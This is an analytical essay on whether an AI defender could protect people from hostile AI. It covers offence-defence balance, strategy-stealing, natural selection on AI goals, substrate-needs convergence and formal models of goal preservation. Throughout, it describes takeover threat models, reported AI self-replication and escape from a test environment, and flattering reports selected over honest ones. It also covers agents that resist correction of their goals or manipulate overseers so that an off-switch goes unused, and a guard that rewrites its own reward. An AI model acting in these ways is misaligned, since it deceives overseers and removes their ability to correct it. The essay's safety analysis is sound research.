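Byrnes replies differently, pointing out in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* that good AIs can't stop bad ones if nobody knows how to build a powerful good one. Giving the defender the right goals would answer that objection, but if breakthroughs spread within three months, attackers would get them that quickly too. Both sides would then have similar technology, and the result would depend on the offence-defence balance, which LeCun's argument mostly leaves out.

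Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present arsenal, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Similarly, a hostile superintelligence would be fatal if it were the only one, but might be containable if well-behaved systems had far more computing power.

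He grants that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but says the advantage can't be infinite. Suppose attackers have 1% of the world's computing power, defenders have 10%, and ordinary business uses the rest. If only computing power mattered, the defenders would win as long as stopping an attack took less than ten times as much as launching one.

The margin is smaller when the defender has several domains to guard. A defender that splits its 10% evenly among five has only 2% in each, while the attacker can put its whole 1% into one. The defender then wins only if defence takes less than twice the resources of attack. It can recover much of the lost margin if it sees where the attack is coming and moves its resources in time, which is another reason to value good detection.

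A large lead in resources would also reduce the pressure on a defender to rewrite itself. With ten times its rival's computing power, it could use that power less efficiently and still win, so it could reject risky changes and take its time checking the others. But if the rival's efficiency kept doubling while the defender's stayed the same, the tenfold advantage would be gone after three or four doublings.

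Lawful defenders have a good chance of getting such a lead. Barten and Martin note that these defenders can have legal access to money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and help from the authorities. An attacker has to steal much of this or do without, and large data centres are hard to hide. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures at all times. He also cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can mobilise quickly when they have to.

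Many of the objections to Barak's argument concern particular weapons. In the LessWrong discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one commenter argues that AI could produce many dangerous technologies within a few years, and that defenders would need to counter each one in time. Stopping an asteroid headed for Earth in 1825 would have been possible in principle, but nobody alive then could have done it. Another commenter raises mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules that might escape natural immunity. A third thinks such bacteria would be too hard to build and that people could eventually counter them.

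Barak replies that people could contain hostile systems that were completely outmatched, as North Korea is by the United States, a much larger gap than the one between the United States and Russia. He says he isn't promising safety. His argument is convincing for attacks that develop slowly enough for the stronger side to respond, but much less so for a weapon that a small group can build in secret and use once.

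### Copying the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, offers a more general reason for optimism, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy to gain about as much. They could also decide later what to do with that influence.

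Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people, helped by well-behaved AI, control the other 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the hostile AI and with an equally good strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with about 1% of the influence, so people should keep about 99%. "Stealing" is a term from game theory that means only that an equally good strategy was available all along, so nobody has to spy on the hostile AI or wait for it to move.

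Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He still considers it a good enough approximation to reason with, partly because a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy when it can stop the minority.

A defender's most troubling weakness is that it has to keep people alive. An AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and the defender has no equivalent threat. Protecting people could require enormous resources. One of Barak's commenters thinks defence might hold up well even against very advanced AI, but perhaps only if everyone lived inside a high-security biological laboratory. Christiano notes that machines could instead be the more vulnerable side, since they depend on complex infrastructure that may also be fragile.

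If a defender does whatever its owners want, a rival can also try to manipulate the owners into changing their minds. LeCun's AI assistants would help people resist this manipulation, but only if people listened to them.

A hostile AI could also gain influence because it can spend all its resources on seeking power, while people spend some of theirs on eating, travelling and raising children. If the hostile AI has 1% of all resources and invests all of it, while people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment and could end up with about 9% of the influence.

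*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show how caring about the outcome can be a weakness. Players A and B take turns choosing whether to press a button, pass or surrender. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both players lose. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a loss for both at 0.

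If A passes, B will press, because $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can foresee this, so its choices are worth:

- $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ if it presses the button;
- $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ if it passes and B presses;
- $2$ if it surrenders.

A surrenders, although it had the same button and the first move. The strategy-stealing argument works only in games where one side's loss is always the other's gain, and here both can lose. With these odds, A surrenders whenever it values B's victory at more than 60% of its own. A defender wouldn't surrender to a rival that meant to kill everyone, since surrendering would save no one, but it might well surrender to one that would rule people badly and let them live, if the alternative was a war that could destroy them all.

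The argument can also fail because of timing. The 99% can't use their resources against an attacker they don't know exists, and if a first strike succeeds, no defenders are left to copy it. Christiano's symmetry works better in a long competition for resources than in a conflict where either side can eliminate the other within hours.

Wei Dai, who debated the assumption with Christiano, argues that a defender that acts only on plans its overseers understand would be like a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person may know that the program is gaining better positions but be unable to do anything about it without letting another program choose every move. Christiano answers that people could ask the defender to gather useful resources and keep humans in control, even if they don't follow each step. That seems reasonable if the defender's goals are right, but the overseers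 may have no way to tell, which is the problem of trust that Byrnes raises.

### Obedient AI in many hands

Even if every AI did what its owner wanted, some owners might order an attack. Seth Herd, who also writes about AI safety, expects the first AGIs to follow instructions rather than pursue the good of humanity, because obedience looks easier to achieve, it lets developers correct mistakes, and people who run powerful projects tend to like being in charge. He also doubts that the first owners would use their AGI to stop everyone else from building one. The AGI might not be capable of that, and its owners might lack the nerve or fear starting a nuclear war.

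More and more people would then own an AGI that could improve itself. Herd fears that one of them would eventually tell their AGI to hide, build up its strength and take over. It could set up automated factories in a remote place and develop new weapons there, so good network security might not stop it. Each owner would know that the others could do the same, and whoever struck first would probably win.

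The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many owners AGI has. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war with each other. If each of nine AGI owners had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ordering an attack, there would be an average of one attack about every 110 years, compared with one every year if there were a thousand owners. Herd thinks humanity might survive for a while, though not indefinitely, with a handful of AGI systems under a few governments.

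One reader of Herd's argument objected that if the first to attack wins, the first well-meaning owner could also have acted first and stopped the others, so doing that can't be so hard. Herd replied that it might be possible but still very difficult. In one version of his worry, stopping the others would also be bloody, so decent people would put it off until it became even bloodier. A defender with the right goals is especially likely to hesitate in this way.

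### Drastic remedies

If ordinary defence isn't enough, the remaining options are fairly extreme. Byrnes considers three: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct, and building a massive defence system against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe.

The AI Nanny would rely on forcible prevention, which faces the same difficulty of reaching every rival, including governments. A friendly AGI that nobody could correct would avoid the delays of supervision, but its errors would be permanent. Waiting for a catastrophe might produce the political will that is missing now, if enough people and institutions survived to use it.

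Byrnes thinks that some of these measures may be technically possible, but that people are unlikely to carry them out. Safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

Herd hopes for a milder form of prevention. He imagines that the first governments to talk with a superhuman AI will see how dangerous its spread would be and agree to a worldwide halt on new AGI projects. They would use their own systems to enforce the halt with as little force as possible, and share the benefits of those systems so that other countries accept the deal. This would keep the number of possible attackers small and leave the defenders with most of the computing power, the conditions in which Barak's and Christiano's arguments are strongest. The agreement would have to come early, while there were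 still few enough AGI owners to reach one.

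## Whether natural selection would wear down a defender's goals

A defender strong enough to hold off every attacker could still stop protecting people if its goals changed. Natural selection is one way they could change. If the versions of a defender that last longest and spread furthest happen to care slightly less about people, its goals will wear down even though nobody wanted them to. Selection could act between competing AI systems and also within a single defender, on the programs and machines that make it up.

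### Why selfish AI systems might spread

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
2. Inheritance: later members resemble the earlier ones they came from.
3. Unequal copying: some variants spread faster than others.

This list doesn't include genes, so the same logic can apply to ideas, products and software. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread further when Microsoft eventually built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same underlying technology.

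Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies and armies want systems for different purposes, so the systems will vary. Developers build new systems from old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse the designs and data that worked before. People also copy successful systems more than unsuccessful ones. The fitness of a type of AI system is how fast it gains copies or resources compared with other types.

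Some traits that help an AI system spread, such as accuracy, are welcome. But a system can also spread because it seems useful when it isn't, because switching it off would be inconvenient, or because it is good at gaining power. Hendrycks compares a system whose rule is "don't break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system has every option the first has and more, so it should usually do better.

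He calls such systems selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs leaves more offspring of its own, though it doesn't understand genetics. An AI system could likewise behave selfishly without wanting anything for itself.

A defender's goals could wear down in the same way. One version might never shut down a hospital's network, while another does so when it calculates that the benefit is large enough. If attackers learn to hide in hospital networks, the second version will stop more attacks, so its owner will install it at more sites and build the next version from it. After many rounds, the defender might treat patients as expendable, although nobody decided that it should.

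Hendrycks expects this to happen fast. A human generation lasts decades, but AI systems that modify themselves could pass through several generations in minutes. Reviewers who check a defender once a year might then be examining a very distant descendant of the system they last approved.

### Selection with people in charge

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs vary, inherit traits and leave unequal numbers of puppies, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Breeders kept the gentle dogs and either killed the ones that attacked people or prevented them from reproducing. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when people control which animals reproduce, selection favors the traits they want.

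Boudry and Friederich say AI is still domesticated in the sense that people decide which models to develop, release and retire. People do still make those decisions, even though AI now does much of the work of building models. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to weed out models that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost that control. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own "go feral", and AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power could do the same. After many generations, these systems might well resist being switched off.

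A company that breeds AI systems for safety may lose to a competitor that breeds them for performance. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation, where airlines competed fiercely and flying still became much safer. Passengers wanted safety, regulators insisted on it, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

Aviation is an encouraging precedent for failures that everyone can see. An owner will usually find out if a defender lets an attacker through, but there may be no visible sign for years that a new version cares slightly less about people than the last one. An owner who chooses versions by their results would therefore select strongly for strength and only weakly for good goals.

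Owners may also select for the wrong thing without realising it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich, seeing no reason for AI to want to dominate people, because users select it for being useful. It warns instead of flattery, since a system that pleases its users does well even when it confirms their mistakes. A defender selected this way might keep reporting that everything was under control even when it was not.

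Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and armies could breed lethal AI. A defender would be unusual among domesticated systems because its owners would deliberately select it for beating other AI systems.

### How close AI is to going feral

Two biologists and an AI researcher drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, where people set the standard for success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it.

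One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites, without anyone designing them. It ran safely inside a sealed environment. Müller and colleagues fear that current methods are moving towards the same conditions outside sealed environments, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself. Boudry replies that this is still a breeder case, because people chose the coding tests that determine which of its versions produce offspring.

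They disagree most sharply about which traits people select for. Müller and colleagues note that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which had little effect on whether people could control them. But people select AI for intelligence, they argue, and humans can control animals because humans are more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

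His example works for chess because skill at chess doesn't help a program escape from a computer. But a defender's owners would want it to break into hostile systems, see through deception, survive attempts to disable it and keep working after losing some of its machines. Selection for these abilities would also make it better able to resist its overseers, if it ever wanted to.

The two sides also disagree about copying between lineages. AI developers borrow heavily from each other, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection because it mixes the lines of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the opposite worry, that an AI system might work out what it needs to survive and then find code that does it, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics partly by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria. Borrowing probably makes competition between whole lineages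 less important, but it also lets a single piece of code that helps systems persist spread through all of them.

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, which published a reply in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even human breeders can go badly wrong, because they can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests tend to miss rare disasters.

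Tests can easily miss a rare but disastrous flaw. If a new version of a defender made a disastrous decision once in every 100,000 incidents, 10,000 test incidents would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Over a million real incidents, the defender would make about ten such decisions. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testing only behaviour carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, a flawed defender could harm far more people than a badly bred dog could.

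Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about deception. They warn that an AI system that deceives people could use its influence to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks talk of deception is misleading here, because a moth whose wing markings fool predators leaves more offspring, whereas a language model's lies don't affect whether it is copied. That is often true of a chatbot answering a stranger, but much less so of a defender whose owners read its reports and then decide whether to expand or replace it. If flattering reports lead to more copies, selection will favour them whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone.

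There is some evidence that AI systems could reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, setting up many short-lived working environments to avoid detection. These cases show copying but not many generations of inherited change, so they are not yet evolution, as Müller and colleagues say of the experiments. But they make it harder than it was a few years ago to argue that people fully control AI reproduction.

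Both sides want to stop anyone from releasing self-replicating AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over reproduction, because partial control can backfire. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, a defender that catches most feral AI systems would leave the ones best at hiding.

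Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems probably will go feral one day. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he wants docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones. His argument that evolving attackers rarely win outright gives some comfort, but he acknowledges that human hunters drove many large animals to extinction. He replies that people, unlike those animals, would have comparably intelligent allies in domesticated AI, but this helps only if the AI stays domesticated while it fights.

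### Where a defender among rivals would stand

Whether a defender is in a breeder or an ecosystem scenario depends on how its owners run it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a useful checklist in their response to the PNAS paper. They would examine five properties of an AI deployment before deciding whether it can evolve:

| Property | Would a self-modifying defender have it? |
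|---|---|
| It can start new copies of itself | Probably, if it must respond to attacks in many places at once |
| Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist | Yes |
| It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or retraining itself | Yes |
| Something favours some variants over others | Yes; attacks destroy some versions, and owners copy the ones that win |
| It can act on the outside world | Yes, or it could not defend anyone |

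Owners could still prevent a defender from starting copies of itself. Rana and Singh recommend forbidding AI systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and giving every variant a signature that lets people revoke it. They also recommend that developers record each lineage's instructions, memories and tools. These rules would help people see how a defender had changed. But they would also slow the defender against rivals that seize new servers freely, and owners who were losing would be tempted to relax the rules.

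A defender among rivals would therefore probably start in a breeder scenario, with people choosing which versions to copy, but the surrounding ecosystem of rivals would limit which versions they could safely choose. A government that kept choosing gentle but weak versions might lose to its rivals, and its preferences would then no longer affect which versions were copied.

Shepherds largely solved a similar problem by breeding guardian dogs that fight wolves but are gentle with sheep. They had centuries to do it, they could see how each dog treated the flock, and the wolves weren't redesigning themselves. Developers of an AI defender would have much less time and would find it much harder to observe the trait they most wanted to keep.

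If people could no longer keep up, the defender might choose its own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that an intelligent system could plan its own evolution and discard changes it disliked, so selection still wouldn't be blind. A defender with good goals would then choose successors with good goals. This is a strong objection to the idea that self-modification automatically leads to selfishness, but it requires the defender to predict how each change will affect its successor's goals. Foresight also doesn't remove the pressure from rivals. A defender might deliberately give up a scruple because it would otherwise lose, and it judges that losing would be worse for people. It could make further concessions for the same reason, many times over.

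Selection could also wear away concern for people in a whole population of well-designed systems. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* summarises an argument by Brendan Kelters, who says that selection preserves one party's willingness to help another for the other's sake only if the two are related or the one being helped can reward help or punish its absence. People and AI systems aren't related, and as AI takes over more roles, people will have less to offer or threaten with. Kelters calls the result "systematic alignment decay" and recommends having as little AI as possible.

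People can slow this decay by keeping control of the resources a defender needs. As long as voters control the budget that pays for its computing power, protecting them improves its fitness. That advantage disappears if the defender earns its own money or gets its resources from other AI systems. Kelters's argument concerns where selection eventually leads, so it doesn't show that a defender would change within any particular period. Selection also doesn't always remove helpfulness entirely. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), it can favour a mixture of behaviour that helps people and behaviour that serves the AI itself, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. The results of such models depend on how well people can reward the systems that help them.

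Cooperation among defenders might help too. A commenter in *AI and Evolution* suggests that AI systems may be able to read each other's source code, identify the altruistic ones and form groups that exclude selfish systems. These groups could then outcompete groups of selfish systems. This wouldn't work for present systems, because nobody can reliably read goals from their weights. The commenter also notes that a system can care about others and still be "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, if caring helps it spread.

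### Selection among a defender's own parts

A defender with no rivals would escape selection between AI systems. According to a theory called substrate-needs convergence, it would still face selection within itself. Forrest Landry, Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have developed and promoted this theory, which takes its name from the substrate, the physical material that a system runs on. They allow the most favourable starting point, a dominant AI that begins with the right goals, and argue that it would still end up killing everyone. The argument runs as follows:

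1. A powerful AI consists of a great many parts, including programs, copies, factories and chips. These parts learn, change and affect each other.
2. No system can predict all the effects of its actions, so some changes to the parts will escape its notice.
3. Some of these unnoticed changes happen to help the parts last longer or become more numerous. Those changes remain, while others disappear.
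4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. The changes therefore build up until they override the goals the AI started with.
6. Machines need different conditions from living things, so a world that increasingly suits the machines eventually becomes one in which people can't live.

For example, one of a defender's maintenance programs might happen to order more cooling equipment than its data centre needs. If that centre then breaks down less often, the defender might copy the program to its other centres. Each copy would use a little more land, water and electricity. No single decision would harm anyone, but thousands of changes like this could leave less and less for people.

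The parts may not even have to reproduce for natural selection to act on them. Most biologists treat reproduction as necessary, but the simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* offer a proof of concept for selection among units that never copy themselves. If that is right, servers or factories could be subject to selection simply because some last longer than others.

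The argument depends mainly on the claim that the control needed always exceeds the control available. Supporters argue that sensors are noisy, every model of the world leaves things out, and an AI that shapes world events would have to include itself in its model. They also argue that making the AI more intelligent adds parts, and that the possible interactions grow faster than the number of parts. Going from one thousand parts to two thousand, for example, roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from about 500,000 to about two million. Supporters also cite a Boeing aircraft that lost a panel in flight even though two earlier disasters had led to closer scrutiny of the company.

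These reasons show that control is never perfect. But a system can tolerate mistakes for as long as it removes them quickly enough. Suppose a defender finds and removes a share $r$ of the harmful changes inside it each month, the rest multiply by $1+g$, and $a$ new ones appear. If $N_t$ is the number of harmful changes in month $t$, then

$$N_{t+1} = (1-r)(1+g)N_t + a.$$

If a defender removes half of the competing AI systems each month, the number of survivors then grows by 20%, and 100 new systems appear, the total levels off at 250. It might be possible to live with that many. If the defender removes only 10% a month and the other rates stay the same, the total grows by at least 8% a month without limit.

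Substrate-needs convergence requires something like this runaway case to hold for every possible AI, however much effort it puts into finding errors. Nobody has published a proof that convinced the sceptics. One reader who asked to see the proof was told that conveying even the shape of the argument takes patience and several long calls. The best support for the claim may be the analogy with antibiotic resistance. A defender removes the changes it can detect, leaving those it detects badly, so $r$ may fall over time. But a defender can also invent new detection methods, and the theory has to establish that these would not keep up.

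Critics have objected that the theory describes an incompetent superintelligence, one that puts too little effort into monitoring itself. Human engineers keep some very complicated systems running with few failures by using spare capacity and backups, and by not pushing every machine to its limit. A more intelligent system should be better at this. A defender with no rivals could certainly be that careful, but one in a close contest might need its spare capacity for fighting. Selection inside a defender therefore becomes more dangerous when there is also selection between defenders.

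The argument is also weak on timing. If selection took a billion years to corrupt a defender, it would hardly matter to anyone alive today. Supporters deny that the argument needs such long periods, but without an estimate of how fast harmful changes build up and how fast a capable system could remove them, the argument can't be used to predict whether trouble would come in ten years or ten million years.

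One reader suggested that if people can work out that any such AI will eventually turn on them, an AI that cares about people should be able to work it out too. It might then switch itself off, perhaps after making sure that nobody could build another. A supporter replied that it might instead decide that caring about people was hopeless and pursue something else. Landry, Ellen and Petillo conclude that people shouldn't build such systems, which would rule out most of the stronger defenders proposed so far.

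### Whether error correction would keep the goals fixed

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years or more. Much of their case depends on error correction, which computers already use to keep data intact on imperfect hardware.

The simplest method is to keep several copies and let them vote. Suppose a defender stores its goals in three places, and each copy has a 1% chance of changing in a given period, independently of the others. The original is lost only if at least two copies change before anyone repairs them, and the probability of that is

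$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. At the end of each period, the defender restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. Over a hundred periods, a single unprotected copy has a 63% chance of changing, while the three copies have only about a 3% chance of losing the original. With eleven copies, the risk in each period is less than one in two billion.

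Regular repair is essential. If nobody compared the three copies for a hundred periods, each would have a 63% chance of having changed. The chance that at least two had changed would be about 70%, so three copies would be less reliable than one.

This is a good answer to the idea that small random errors must build up. Supporters of substrate-needs convergence accept that error correction works very well for stored bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software doesn't constantly change. But they doubt that the same methods can protect a system that keeps learning while changing the world around it.

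Goals are harder to preserve than bits because they have to guide decisions about things their designers never imagined. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but courts now forbid some punishments that they once allowed. A defender could preserve the instruction "protect people from harm" perfectly and still have to decide whether "harm" includes an AI persuading people to hand over their savings, or a treatment that makes them happier but easier to control.

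Storing the whole model instead of a sentence helps somewhat, because the model contains its way of interpreting the sentence. A perfect copy of the weights will respond to the same input in the same way. But it may respond badly to a kind of input that didn't exist when people tested it. Every identical copy would make the same mistake, so a vote among them wouldn't reveal it.

Voting has the same weakness as layered defences, because one cause can change several copies at once. Suppose each period carries a 0.1% chance that something alters all the copies together, such as a successful attack on the software they share. Then the risk per period can't fall below 0.1%, whether there are three copies or eleven, and over a hundred periods it adds up to about 10%. Storing the copies in different countries protects them against fires and power failures but does little against a flaw they all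 contain.

In a self-modifying defender, the most important shared cause would be its own updates. The defender detects random damage because one copy disagrees with the others, but an approved update changes all the copies. If the update also makes the defender care slightly less about people, the copies will still agree. Error correction will then preserve the new goals as faithfully as it preserved the old ones, and would even undo an accidental return to the old goals.

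The defender could avoid some of this by keeping an early version that never receives updates and having it judge each proposed change. The early version wouldn't have the faults that later updates introduced, though it would keep any it started with. It would also have to judge successors that are more capable than itself and that use designs and ideas missing from its training. Meanwhile, rivals that skipped this check would keep improving.

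## Formal models of whether an agent would keep its own goals

Overseers would find it much easier to keep a defender's goals fixed if the defender also wanted them fixed. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost every advanced AI system would protect its goals from change. He considered a single agent deciding whether to rewrite itself, with no rivals. Later researchers formalized his argument and found that it holds only for some kinds of agent.

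### Judging a new goal by the old one

A system with a goal chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal. Rewriting its own software matters more than most actions because it affects everything the system does afterwards. The system judges a rewrite by its current goal. A future version with a different goal would serve the current one badly, so the system rejects a rewrite that would replace its goal.

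In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist might suggest that it should want to burn them instead. The agent would be pleased with the fires after the change, but it still loves books when it decides whether to agree, so it would have reason to refuse. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the argument to a milder change. A chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

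If this is right, a defender that cared about people would reject an update that made it care slightly less, and would study itself closely before changing anything. Omohundro also expects such systems to write their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Later versions will also rewrite themselves, and a clear statement of the goal helps ensure that their changes serve it.

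He allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different utility function. To save memory, an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And if it has rivals, it might come to value revenge in order to deter them.

The argument assumes that the agent can foresee how a rewrite will affect its goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), which argues in the same tradition, also assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled, can rank any two outcomes consistently, and weighs uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. Omohundro expects agents to become consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip. This gives agents a reason to avoid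 circular preferences, but they could still have no preference between some outcomes. Clark notes that a leading proposal for AI that accepts shutdown deliberately leaves such gaps in the AI's preferences.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute a more basic step, the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that it only requires an agent to pursue the goals it currently has. If an agent drops a goal, it will do less to achieve that goal later, but by then the goal is no longer its own, so it hasn't failed to pursue a goal it still had.

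A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem* replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that it is irrational for her not to press the button on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it, even if doing nothing may be rational on the second day, once she has lost interest.

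The reply works if Marian cares about the wall itself. Another commenter wrote the two possibilities as formulas. An agent might maximise $\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$, which scores every future state $s_t$ by the agent's current values, or $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$, which scores each state by the agent's values at that time. Only the first kind of agent has Omohundro's reason to protect its goals. Southan and colleagues seem right that rationality alone doesn't make an agent the first kind, so developers would have to make sure that a defender is.

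### Three kinds of agent and an easier goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what follows from each way of valuing the future. At each step $t$, their agent chooses a pair

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1}),$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is something it does in the world and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy instead, meaning the rule that picks its actions. It can make any change at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do.

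A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by multiplying the value of each later step by another factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

Everitt and colleagues define three agents by the value $Q$ that each assigns to an action. In shortened notation, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the expected value, $\pi$ for the agent's present policy and $V$ for the value of everything after the current step:

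$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right] \\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep determining its actions no matter what it rewrites. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, will determine its later actions.

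Suppose an AI guard watches a building, and its utility each night is the share of break-ins it stops. It expects to stop 90%. One evening it finds a bug that would let it replace this goal with an easier one that scores every night as a perfect 1. From the next night on, it would have no reason to watch the doors, and only 20% of break-ins would fail. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three agents value the choice as follows:

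| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of taking the easier goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $0.9 / 0.1 = 9$ | $1 / 0.1 = 10$ | Takes the easier goal |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | 9 | $0.9 + 0.9 \times (0.2 / 0.1) = 2.7$ | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic guard gives itself the highest possible score and stops guarding. The ignorant guard sees no difference between the options, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic guard foresees that thieves would empty the building if it stopped guarding, and judges this to be bad by its present goal.

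Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent is safe in general. If its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then for every later policy $\pi_t$ and every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

The result is that each later version's choices are worth as much, by the original utility function, as the original version's would have been. The proof goes one step at a time. An optimal agent won't pick a successor that would act worse in some situation it might meet, because it could do better by keeping its current policy. It can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that makes the same decisions. The argument for R²AI assumed that each safe version would produce another safe one. Everitt and colleagues derive a similar step, but they must assume a perfect optimiser.

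### What a faithful agent might still do

The theorem covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it. If the guard's utility is higher when its cameras record fewer break-ins, the guard could switch off the cameras without changing its goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot that maximises a counter of games won and finds that it can increase the counter directly. He thinks a goal about what happens in the world would avoid this, but such a goal is much harder to specify.

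A realistic agent also defends a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would resist designers who tried to fix a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent might rewrite itself to stop that learning, because its present function gives it no reason to want a different one.

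Even a defender with a good goal might try to weaken its overseers. Clark argues that any agent that treats its goal as settled, and sees no benefit in being corrected, will regard its overseers' power to change that goal as a risk. A goal of protecting human welfare rules out killing the overseers but not making sure they never use their power. Suppose ten officials can switch off a defender of eight billion people, and its goal adds up everyone's welfare. Manipulating those ten would barely lower the total. Clark accepts that an agent unsure of its goal could prefer to leave the off-switch working, because it might learn something from being corrected.

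*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a different remedy, a procedure for turning a goal into one under which the agent accepts updates to its goal. The procedure works provided that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself as an end in itself. If, roughly, changing the goal also has no side effects in the rest of the world, the agent otherwise behaves as it would have under the original goal. If developers could build this into a defender, they would no longer have to choose between a stable goal and a correctable one. However, the proofs assume that someone has already written the original goal in mathematical form.

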